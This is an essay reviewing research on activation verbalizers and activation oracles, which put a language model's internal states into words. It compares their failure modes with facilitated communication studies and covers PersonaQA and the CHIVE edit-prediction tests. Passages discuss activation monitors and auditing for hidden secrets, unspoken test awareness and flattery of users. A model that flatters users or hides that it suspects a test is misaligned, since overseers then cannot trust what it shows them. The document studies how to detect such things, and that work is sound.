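A few controlled studies did report that people had passed on information their facilitators lacked. Cardinal, Hanson and Wakeham (1996) ran one of the best known, in the classrooms where the students usually worked. A member of the research team showed a student a word on a flashcard out of the facilitator's sight and hearing. The facilitator then returned and supported the student in spelling the word on a letter board. The facilitated sessions continued for six weeks, with tests of unfacilitated spelling before and after. Olney (2001), in *Evidence of Literacy in Individuals Labeled with Mental Retardation*, reports that some students succeeded and that performance improved with practice.

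The dispute is about how well the facilitators were blinded. All the target words came from a list of 100 that the facilitators could see. A critic writes in *Does Cardinal, Hanson, and Wakeham's 1996 Study Prove Authorship in FC?* that the recorder, who knew the target word, also stayed in the room and could have accidentally revealed it. Cardinal told this critic in 2025 that the study was not meant to prove authorship.

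The list alone would not have helped much, because a random guess from 100 words is right only 1 percent of the time, but it makes small cues more useful. If the facilitator learns the first letter from the recorder's reaction, only a handful of words may remain. If she learns it from the student, the student has contributed something, but less than the whole word. To tell these possibilities apart, the experimenters would have needed to hide the list and keep everyone who knew the answer out of the room.

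In Weiss, Wagner and Bauman (1996), one autistic boy heard interesting stories while his facilitator was away, then gave specific answers to questions about them through facilitation. Stories may hold a person's attention better than flashcards, which partly answers the complaint that blind tests are artificial. But it is hard to say how many answers a facilitator could guess, since a question about a story often gives away part of the plot. A questioner who knows the story might also reveal answers through their reactions. A stronger version would use questions that someone unfamiliar with the story had failed to answer, and a questioner who had not heard it.

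Marjorie Olney went further than most to make her test comfortable. Nine people played a vocabulary game with their regular facilitators, at home or in other convenient places, and could stop whenever they liked. They chose a word's meaning from four options by pressing one key, so they did not have to find or spell a word. For the blind trials, Olney turned the screen so that the facilitator couldn't see it.

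Four of the nine scored above chance, getting between 41 and 70 percent correct in their successful games. Across all the blind games of at least ten items, the participants got about 44 percent right. Guessing would give 25 percent, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

But Olney sat beside the pair and could see the screen, and she accepted that unintended cues were possible. Players could also stop early, and she left out games of fewer than ten items, so the scores may have missed some bad runs. She then gave the four successful players ten items each without physical support. They got 9 of 40 right, about what they would get by guessing. One man, Gary, got five of his ten. That might reflect real reading ability, but if all four were guessing, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would do as well. Olney concluded that the results were not enough to claim literacy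 unequivocally. A repeat in which she could not see the screen either would have been much more informative.

According to The NESS, Mark Mostert's 2001 review found that the studies with the strictest blinding were all negative, those with partial blinding were mixed, and those with none were all positive. We would expect this if the facilitators were writing the messages. In the matched trials of the Australian and Finnish tests, pairs did far better under similar test conditions when the facilitator had the same information. This counts against the objection that people do worse in stricter tests because those tests are stranger and more stressful.

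### Rapid prompting and spelling to communicate

With the rapid prompting method (RPM) and spelling to communicate (S2C), the assistant usually holds up a letter board or tablet instead of supporting the speller's hand. This removes one route of influence but leaves others. Elleseff, in *Whose Voice Is It?*, notes that the person holding the board can affect the answer, and in RPM may also move the board. Kezuka saw people without disabilities give their partners visual cues, such as stopping their eyes near the correct answer. In the no-touch version of Wegner's experiment, students answered as accurately as those who touched their partner, and still gave their silent partner about a third of the credit.

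The methods are spreading. The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (2026) reports that more than 100 clinics and schools teach them, according to a count on the critics' website. In January 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed several advocates to the federal committee that coordinates autism policy.

*Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate, and Variants* (Schlosser et al., 2026) looked for experiments that could show who was writing. It searched more than 5,800 records and found none that met its criteria. It recommends that people stop using these methods until independent tests show they are valid.

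Willingham calls the review a foregone conclusion, since the reviewers had predicted that they would find few or no studies. They accepted only experiments that controlled what each person knew, and excluded studies of eye movements, finger movements and writing style. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist whose child uses S2C, says the excluded methods are standard in other fields. He argues that his 2020 eye-tracking study shows spellers expressing their own thoughts.

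The narrow criteria make sense for the question of authorship. A speller who looks at a letter before pointing to it is aiming at it, but a cue might have prompted the choice. Still, a review that finds no eligible studies shows only that nobody has published a suitable test. The case against RPM and S2C rests on their similarity to FC and on the principle that those who promote a method should show that it works. This case is weaker than the one against FC, which was itself tested and failed.

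One message-passing study came close to publication in 2018. According to The Transmitter, the researchers had found no evidence of authentic communication between a mother and her minimally verbal son, but the mother withdrew her consent because she believed readers could identify her. In a 2026 commentary, Jaswal and his colleagues say they do not have more message-passing studies in mind. They point instead to people they know who learned with an assistant and now type independently, sometimes after years of practice.

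Such people could be important evidence that assisted teaching can work. But being able to type without help now does not show that they wrote the earlier, assisted messages. David Amaral, the journal editor who invited the commentary, thinks that some autistic people may benefit from these methods. He also considers message passing a reasonable way to identify them, provided that researchers test enough people to distinguish those the methods help from those they don't.

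## Verbalizers that answer from their own knowledge

In the Finnish schools, facilitators who knew only the word "sleeps" added a girl, a bed and the night themselves. A verbalizer can fill gaps in the same way, and it has much more knowledge to draw on because it was trained on a large part of the internet. From an activation that carries little beyond a person's name, it can produce a likely nationality, sport and favourite dish. Li and colleagues tried to find out how much of a verbalizer's output comes from its own knowledge. Understanding their tests requires knowing how an activation gets into a verbalizer, which differs between methods.

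### Four ways to put an activation into words

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) takes the activation at one token and one layer and inserts it into a second prompt, overwriting a placeholder, X, at a chosen layer. The wording of the second prompt influences the answer. For example, "Tell me facts about X" calls for a description, while "The capital of X is" calls for one fact.

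When Ghandeharioun and colleagues took activations for the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great. This suggests that the descriptions tracked the target model's processing. But they also warn that the layers after the insertion point can add information. A correct answer may therefore include information that the activation didn't contain.

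SelfIE, by Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, is similar. They put five placeholders where a user's message would be, overwrite all five with the activation at an early layer, and begin the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". They noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the activation and the rest followed from those two words. So they score each word of the output:

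relevancy = P(word | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no activation)

A word that would have been just as likely without the activation scores near zero. The score is a useful check, but it can't separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's. If the activation carries only Alice's name and the verbalizer fills in "Ireland" itself, removing the activation also removes the name. "Ireland" then becomes less likely and gets a high score, even if the target model had no information about where Alice came from.

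The other two methods train the verbalizer. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train one to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task they also call LatentQA. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a separate language model writes "control prompts", which might give the target model a certain persona, for example, along with questions and answers about them. The target model processes each control prompt, and the researchers store its activations. The verbalizer learns to produce each answer from the activations and the question. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, it receives the activations of every token in the text, whereas Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation of just one.

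Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train on a wider mix of about a million examples. Some are LatentQA questions about the target model's instructions, some are yes/no questions about a text, and most ask for the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The oracle's prompt states the layer, has question marks as placeholders, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers add the activation to the placeholder's existing one instead of overwriting it:

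h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here h is the placeholder's activation, v is the activation from the target model, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers all have the same length.

| Method | What goes in | Where it goes | Accompanying prompt | Trained to read activations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patchscopes | One token's activation | Overwrites a placeholder at a chosen layer | Examples, a request or an unfinished sentence | No |
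| SelfIE | One token's activation | Overwrites five placeholders at an early layer | The start of a summary | No |
| LatentQA | Every token's activation at one layer | Overwrites placeholders at the first layer | A question | Yes |
| Activation oracle | One or more tokens' activations | Added to placeholders after the second layer | The layer number and a question | Yes |

### A benchmark that needs no activations

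Earlier papers had tested Patchscopes and LatentQA on a task called feature extraction. For example, the target model processes a passage that mentions a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. Other categories cover athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, the origins of foods, and the constellations that stars belong to. Li and colleagues repeated this with two models of about eight billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, each reading its own activations. They counted an answer as correct if it appeared in the first 20 tokens of output.

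They added a transcript-only baseline, in which the same model, without the verbalizer's training, saw the original passage and the question but no activations. These are the average scores:

| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The averages for Llama are equal, but the results differ by task. LatentQA did significantly better on athletes' sports (84 against 76 percent) and positions (66 against 59), and significantly worse on the origins of foods (45 against 58). Its lead on athletes might come from extra information in the activations, or from brevity, since LatentQA training teaches short answers and an untrained chat model can use up 20 tokens before it answers.

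The LatentQA verbalizer must have used the activations, because it had no other way to learn which country the passage was about. But the baseline shows that the country was all it needed from them. Ordinary knowledge that both models shared was then enough to name the currency. The benchmark is like the classroom session in which the teacher holds up a ball for both people to see.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer could recover the whole passage. They trained models on 8.8 million passages only to reconstruct text from activations. The models reproduced passages nearly word for word from the activations of every token, but from a single activation they kept the general form and got the details wrong. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are soccer stadiums, so someone reading the incorrect version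 could still name the sport.

Li and colleagues gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model, which saw no activations, and asked it the same questions. With text rebuilt from all the activations, the model averaged 64 percent across the six categories, the same as LatentQA. With text rebuilt from a single activation by the better of two reconstruction models, it averaged about 31 percent, compared with 38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes got credit if the correct answer appeared in any of 32 outputs. When limited to one insertion layer, it averaged about 10 percent.

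The experiment shows that a verbalizer could do the task by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, but not that LatentQA verbalizers work this way internally. In either case, a correct answer on this benchmark is no evidence of privileged information, so the distinction hardly matters to someone reading a readout.

### Teaching the target model something new

A better test needs facts that are in the target model but not in its input. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the point formally: a monitor that reads activations can beat one that reads the transcript only on information that the activations carry and the input does not. Li and colleagues created such information by inventing 72 people and training target models on about 36,000 biographies and interviews of them. Each person has a country, sport, food, drink, music genre and board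 game. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

- In the original version, the facts fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, likes biryani and plays cricket.
- In the shuffled version, the researchers exchanged facts between people. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and skis.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the facts are all made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

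The target model then processed only the sentence "My name is Mohammad Aziz". The verbalizer, which had no training on these people, had to complete phrases such as "The country of origin for".

LatentQA named the right country 72 percent of the time on the original version but only 3 percent of the time on the shuffled version. On the fantasy version, LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero for all six attributes, although the target model itself could supply 50 to 92 percent of the invented facts, depending on the attribute.

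The shuffled version allows something close to a mismatched trial. The target model has learned that Mohammad Aziz is from France, while the verbalizer would guess Pakistan from the name. Li and colleagues scored the answers against both sets of facts, and did the same for a target model that had learned the original facts. Averaging their results over the six attributes gives this table:

| Verbalizer | Facts the target model had learned | Answers matching the original facts | Answers matching the shuffled facts |
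| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LatentQA | Original | 33% | 4% |
| LatentQA | Shuffled | 40% | 4% |
| Patchscopes | Original | 23% | 11% |
| Patchscopes | Shuffled | 24% | 12% |

The scores in the last column barely changed for the targets that had learned the shuffled facts. They would have been much higher if the answers had reflected what those targets learned. On the country questions, with a target that had learned the shuffled facts, LatentQA's answer matched the original country 94 percent of the time and the learned country 3 percent of the time. The verbalizer supplied the answers itself, as the facilitators did in Wheeler's picture tests.

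This comparison has a weakness, because Wheeler's communicators couldn't know what was on the facilitator's picture, but the target model began as an ordinary Llama model and presumably still associates the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, even after its later training. So "Pakistan" could have been in the activation too. The table shows that the new facts had no visible influence on the answers, but it can't show that the old ones came only from the verbalizer.

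### Teaching the verbalizer instead

The reverse arrangement avoids that problem. Li and colleagues built a larger fantasy dataset of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and trained the verbalizer on it. The target was a plain Llama model that had not been trained on any of these names or facts. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target would score zero.

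LatentQA averaged 27 percent and Patchscopes 37 percent. Words like "Zephyrball" can't have come from the target model, because it had never encountered them. The activation carried a name, and the verbalizer supplied the rest of the answer from its own knowledge.

It is less clear that the verbalizer was recalling facts about each person. Before its LatentQA training, it could recall 97 percent of the sports it had learned, but as a verbalizer it got only 26 percent right. With ten possible answers, random guessing gives at least 10 percent, and repeating a common answer can do better. Some of the score may come from guessing among the fantasy world's sports, which the verbalizer had learned. The invented words came from the verbalizer whether it recalled a person's sport or guessed.

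In a related test, the target model had learned the fantasy facts about everyone, but the verbalizer had learned them for only 160 of the people. Li and colleagues asked about the other 40. LatentQA averaged 24 percent and Patchscopes 35 percent, almost the same as when the target knew nothing. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different people, but it gives no sign that the target's knowledge helped.

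In one of their smaller experiments, Li and colleagues did find that the target contributed. They gave target models a description of a person from the shuffled set, ending with "Their name is", and asked a verbalizer for the name. The verbalizer had learned the original facts, in which the description fits nobody. It never produced any part of the right name when the target had also learned the original facts. When the target had learned the shuffled facts instead, the verbalizer produced the right first or last name in up to 14 percent of cases, but never the full name.

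Here the answers changed when the target changed, even though the verbalizer stayed the same. The effect was largest in the last layers, where the target was about to output the first name, and Li and colleagues explain that a closely related model could simply complete the answer from there. They note that the logit lens would be a better tool for this. The design is still sound, and the result shows that a target's contribution can be detected when there is one.

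### Content from the verbalizer's prompt

Li and colleagues also changed the wording of the questions. Four harmless rephrasings lowered LatentQA's average accuracy by about 4 percentage points and Patchscopes' by about 1, though one rephrasing lowered the score for foods by as much as 60 percent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy more than the rephrasings did, especially for LatentQA.

In one case, the LatentQA verbalizer received activations from a passage about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin. When the question included a tentative guess that the currency was the forint, the verbalizer corrected it to the New Zealand dollar. When the question instead stated that the currency must be the shekel, with activations from the same passage, the verbalizer answered, "The official currency is indeed the Shekel." Li and colleagues found that the verbalizer was more likely to reject a false suggestion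 about a well-known country, as one would expect if it was checking the suggestion against its own general knowledge.

A verbalizer's answer can also draw on other text in its prompt. *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (Bai, 2026) describes an activation oracle that had to judge whether a conversation was a test of the target model. One reason in its answer was that "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". The conversation had neither feature, but the oracle's own prompt contained a layer number and a row of placeholders. This oracle was trained narrowly, and Bai did not see the problem in the released oracles, which had more varied training.

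### Whether the facts were there to read

Li and colleagues conclude that verbalizers often report their own knowledge. This may not explain the low PersonaQA scores, because it might be that no method could have done better.

Patchscopes' few good scores on the shuffled facts included 24 percent for sports and 27 percent for board games, well above the text-only baseline. But it had 32 chances at each question. If each output had just a 1 percent chance of containing the right answer, and the outputs were independent, at least one of the 32 would be right about 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.99³²). To test the effect of the extra chances, Li and colleagues ran a text-only model 32 times per question and counted the question as correct if any answer was right. The model got 19 percent for both sports and board games, and close to zero for foods and drinks, where Patchscopes also failed. The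 similar pattern suggests that Patchscopes mostly benefited from repeated guesses among a small number of sports and games.

A verbalizer can also appear to succeed because it gives one answer often. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a verbalizer on models that each had a different hidden word. For one base model, the verbalizer mentioned "book" in 40 percent of its descriptions of models with other hidden words, so its success with the "book" model is much weaker evidence than it seems.

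Patchscopes scores were also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the feature-extraction jobs one after another instead of in parallel on several processors, the average rose from 38 to 49 percent. Both averages are below the text-only score of 64, but a ten-point gap between two Patchscopes results may reflect only how the jobs were run.

The more serious doubt is whether the target's activations contained the facts in an easily readable form. In the larger fantasy set, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations for 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes averaged about 25 percent, no better than LatentQA. A probe has no prior knowledge of Veloria or Zephyrball, so its failure can't be explained by answers drawn from such knowledge. A model may retrieve a person's favourite drink only when the text makes it relevant, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not.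 Probes can also fail when they have too little training data, and 160 people is a small training set for activations with 4,096 numbers each.

Karvonen and colleagues found another sign that the knowledge was fragile. They built a 100-person version of the shuffled dataset, since the original was not public, and trained several target models on it. The models correctly answered more than 80 percent of open-ended questions such as "What is Maria Silva's favorite sport?" but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", where random guessing would score 50 percent.

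So the low scores have two possible explanations, as a zero did in a simple blinded trial of FC. The verbalizer may have missed facts that were present, or there may have been little to find. Neither explanation makes the readouts trustworthy, because LatentQA named a country when it should have reported finding nothing. Karvonen and colleagues report the same fault in their oracles, which are not trained to express uncertainty and often answer when they have little information.

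### Activation oracles and later verbalizers

Activation oracles do somewhat better on PersonaQA. On the shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues' open-weight models scored about 5 percent without training and about 14 percent with the full training mix. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before those models were trained on anything about Maria Silva. They therefore can't have memorised the shuffled facts, so these scores are evidence that some information came from the target.

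It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the target's activations, because trained oracles may also be better than untrained models at naming popular sports and foods in the expected format. A test would be to give the same oracle activations from the original model, which never learned the facts. If the oracle still scored 14 percent, the improvement would come from better guessing, whereas a drop to 5 percent would mean it came from the target's activations. The Claude result needs this control most, because the narrowest training mix did about as well as the full one for Claude, and the Claude models and oracles also differed from the others in several details of training.

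Oracles have also recovered words from models trained to keep them secret, which is a different and in some ways cleaner test.

More recent work has improved the reading of ordinary text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) point out that when a verbalizer answers a question directly, nobody can tell whether a mistake arose in the reading or in the answering. They therefore use two models. The first turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and the second answers the question from that text alone. They trained the first model to prefer reconstructions that preserve the gist, details, names and numbers of the original passage.

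In a test on short passages, using only the last token's activation from Llama 3.1 8B, the new method scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the older methods, LatentQA scored 0.48, activation oracles 0.42, SelfIE 0.12 and Patchscopes 0.03. Splitting the job makes it easier to assign authorship, because anyone can check whether the answer was in the intermediate text. However, the first model is still a language model and can invent a plausible date.

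All the questions in this comparison were about the passage's content. The new method is openly an improved version of the reconstruction that Li and colleagues used as their control. Its higher score doesn't show whether it would recover the target model's information about where Mohammad Aziz comes from.

Progress in using one model to read another may do more to settle authorship. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral verbalizer to read Llama's activations, it scored between 0 and 20 percent on the six feature-extraction categories. Given a passage about paella and the Balearic Islands, it gave Japan as the dish's origin. They said their training might have been inadequate, and that seems right. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a trained adapter that converts one model's activations into a form another can use. In a comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a small Qwen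 model with this adapter scored 0.44 on Llama's activations, against 0.49 when Llama read its own. With Zhao and colleagues' own method, the Qwen reader did slightly better than Llama. A reader from a different model family probably has different knowledge from the target, which makes mismatched trials easier to set up.

### What a verbalizer has to know

Li and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may need training on the same data as its target. If this were generally true, it would be a serious limitation, because a verbalizer with all the target's knowledge could always answer without the target. But a verbalizer can share two kinds of knowledge with its target, and only one of them is a problem.

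The zeros on the fantasy facts are weak evidence about authorship, because the verbalizers lacked the vocabulary as well as the facts. To report that Gravos Brixuna plays Zephyrball, a verbalizer needs the word "Zephyrball", or at least some means of spelling it, but it doesn't need to know in advance that he plays it. Similarly, a court interpreter needs to know the English name of a witness's sport, but can learn from the testimony that the witness plays it.

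The shuffled facts make a fairer test because they use concepts any language model has learned, such as France and skiing, but only the target has learned to connect them with Mohammad Aziz. Karvonen and colleagues used only this version for that reason. The test on 40 unfamiliar people from the fantasy world had the same advantage, since the verbalizer had learned the vocabulary from the other 160.

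Good scores are not informative when the verbalizer knows the connections itself. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a Patchscopes verbalizer that had not learned the shuffled facts got 2 or 3 percent of them right, whether or not the target had learned them. When both models had learned them, as in a matched trial, accuracy rose to about a third in the early layers.

A verbalizer can also contribute the skill of answering a question without contributing the fact. On yes/no questions about the shuffled facts, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles for Llama and Qwen did better than the target models. The oracles had been trained to answer yes/no questions on hundreds of thousands of other examples, while the targets had learned these facts only from biographies and interviews. If guessing doesn't explain the result, the oracles took facts such as Maria Silva playing hockey from the targets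 and added the ability to answer yes/no questions about them.

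## Answers that could be guessed from the transcript or the question

A verbalizer can be right about a model without adding anything to what the conversation already shows. Suppose a user praises their own poem, the target model praises it too, and the readout describes the model as flattering the user. This description may well be true, but anyone who read the conversation would have suspected it, so the readout is poor evidence that the verbalizer found flattery in the activations.

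For factual questions, Li and colleagues used a transcript-only baseline, which measures how much a reader could have guessed. The baseline matters more for questions about why a model did something, because plausible explanations are easy to think of.

How many answers can be guessed depends on how much text the baseline reader sees. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked oracles why a model working through arithmetic was about to change course. A language model that saw only the few words the activations came from answered none of 181 questions correctly. When it also saw the user's prompt, it answered 51 correctly. An activation can carry information from anywhere earlier in the text, so the fair comparison is with a reader who has all of that text. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific, and a model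 could work out half of those from the preceding text.

Oracles can beat such a baseline. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last activation before the change of course, and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B that read the full text.

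### Predicting what an edit would change

Explanations of a model's behaviour are hard to score because the correct explanation is usually unknown. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) turns explanations into predictions that can be tested. If some feature of a prompt caused a mistake, removing that feature should make the mistake rarer, and a researcher can run the edited prompt repeatedly and count the mistakes. The paper automates this process with a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

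A user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain some animation code. One function, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down, and adds the second number. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names were evidently the cause, since Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses when the pipeline renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else.

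CHIVE finds such cases by running a target model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses, picks out unexpected behaviour, and tests possible causes with roughly 10 to 15 edits. After each edit, the target responds another 30 times, and a separate model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about every response to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

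The researchers turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and they discard the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each one worth testing. The model that describes the edits also doesn't know the results, so its wording can't reveal them.

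A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition it has nothing else. In the other conditions it can make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- With an activation oracle, the predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about its activations.
- With a natural language autoencoder (NLA), it chooses up to 32 positions per call and gets a description of the activation at each.
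- With a sparse autoencoder, it also chooses up to 32 positions, and gets the 15 most active features at each with their labels.

The table shows AUROCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
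| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also did not help Opus with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. When Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus more calls and more positions, its scores stayed between 0.012 below and 0.004 above the baseline. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

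### Why the tools changed answers without improving them

The tools changed Opus's yes-or-no verdict on 8 to 16 percent of claims, usually to "this edit will make no difference". With the NLA, its accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that made no difference, but fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that mattered. We would expect this if the readouts had simply made Opus more likely to predict "no difference" on every claim.

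The readouts gave the predictor some reason to be sceptical, because they usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues had a judge model search the NLA's descriptions for any explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour, or 0.6 percent. When the judge searched the descriptions of every token in the transcript, instead of only the tokens the predictor had chosen, the figure rose to 1.2 percent.

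Vaguer clues were more common. The judge found at least one for 47 percent of the edits that worked, but also for 30 percent of those that didn't. Adding these to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUROC by just 0.001, so the clues seem mostly to repeat information the predictor already had.

Such clues can also mislead. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on Twitch, a streaming site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. The NLA described famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor attributed the name to a representation of a celebrity and predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the predictor had identified that "xqc" appeared only in that setting, and leaned towards the right answer.

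In another case, an omission from the NLA's descriptions helped the predictor. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so the predictor correctly inferred that the edit wouldn't help.

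The tools in this test were read-only. If the predictor could have edited the prompt or changed the activations, it could have run something close to the experiment instead of predicting the result. This rule excluded interventions such as the one that changed the planned word from "rabbit" to "mouse". The rule also left the highest possible score unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without trying them.

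The task is also a proxy, since anyone who can run the target model can make the edit and see the result. Researchers most want to read activations when no edit can settle the question, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for uncheckable ones. That seems reasonable, but CHIVE only includes causes in the prompt, where a transcript reader has the best chance of finding them. Similar tools have helped auditors find secrets and habits that researchers had trained into a model, and these may leave no trace in the prompt.

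Some researchers value verbalizers mainly as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. To see how much verbalizers add, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the rhyme planned in advance. They described only the behaviour to two Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper came out, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, both models included the published cause in their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. However, the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have hinted at them by accident, as a questioner who knows the story might in a test of facilitated communication.

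### Privileged compared with which reader?

A baseline also depends on who is reading the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for facts that a model might infer to predict the next word, but that its training as an assistant had probably not taught it to report. They chose a blog author's age group, the period when a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed any text that gave away the answer.

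They then asked Qwen3-8B for each fact in 32 wordings. Qwen read either the text itself or only an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight random points in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, so a badly phrased question is unlikely to explain the result.

The descriptions therefore seem to convey privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense, but the information was in the original texts, and Qwen had been unable to report it. When Bazzani and Mossing gave those texts to Claude Opus 4.8, it did much better than Qwen had done with either the texts or the descriptions.

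So the same description can be privileged compared with Qwen's own answers and still be redundant for someone who can prompt Opus. An auditor checking a small model might do better to give the text to a large one. An auditor checking the most capable model available has no stronger model to use, and would gain more from a verbalizer that outperformed the model's own reading of the text. The results for Qwen don't show whether a verbalizer could do this for a model like Opus, whose answers about these facts are already fairly good.

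The comparison with Opus doesn't settle who wrote the descriptions either. As in the example of the Irish user, the verbalizer may have drawn the conclusion itself from clues in Qwen's activations, a skill it could have learned in training. One way to find out is to give a text reader the same training. Bauer and colleagues trained a copy of the target model on the same task as their oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only early in the project and do not consider it strong evidence. They also point out that if text readers always matched oracles, an oracle wouldn't be a better monitor, but it could still show whether a particular activation contains some information.

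In a related comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and also trained each model on the same data about the other. If a model could draw on its internal state, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but neither model did better. Belinda Li and colleagues had earlier found such an advantage in the same two models, in a narrower test that used hints planted in the prompt, so the question is still open.

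### Whether a hint was present and whether it changed the answer

If a user suggests option B and the model chooses B, both facts are in the transcript. Whether the suggestion changed the answer depends on what the model would have chosen without it, which the transcript doesn't show.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could report that a misleading cue had influenced Qwen's answer. They gave Qwen a set of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If Qwen now answered correctly, they counted it as influenced, and if it gave the same wrong answer, they counted it as not influenced. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty. A judge model then read the NLA's description of the activation at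 the last square and estimated the probability that the square had influenced Qwen.

An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar. In its transcripts, the squares marked either all the right answers or all wrong ones, and the researchers checked whether the NLA reported which. Which answers the squares marked is a fact about the text, so a verbalizer can get it right by describing the text well. In the newer test, the influenced and uninfluenced cases both contain a misleading square and a wrong answer.

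The NLA's score on the newer test did not improve after the first 100 of 500 training iterations, and changes to the method that helped on most other tests did not help on this one. Bazzani and Mossing, citing the CHIVE results, suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* gives evidence that an NLA's descriptions may contain some of this information. Sood asked two models survey questions with and without some pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen option C. From the words in the NLA's descriptions, a simple classifier predicted the model's answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUROC of at least 0.81. It predicted whether the pressure had changed the answer with an AUROC of only about 0.6,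 no better than a classifier given only the answer.

A linear probe on the same activations did better. When the pressure was a supposed majority opinion, the probe scored 0.86 and the description 0.58. When it was a short biography of someone with a stated preference, the probe scored 0.68 and the description 0.60. Even the higher score doesn't prove that the activations represented the influence. Sood counted an answer as changed only if it moved to the suggested option, so the probe could have done well partly by detecting that the answer matched the suggestion. The answer would also match if the model had agreed with the suggestion all along.

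### Answers suggested by the question

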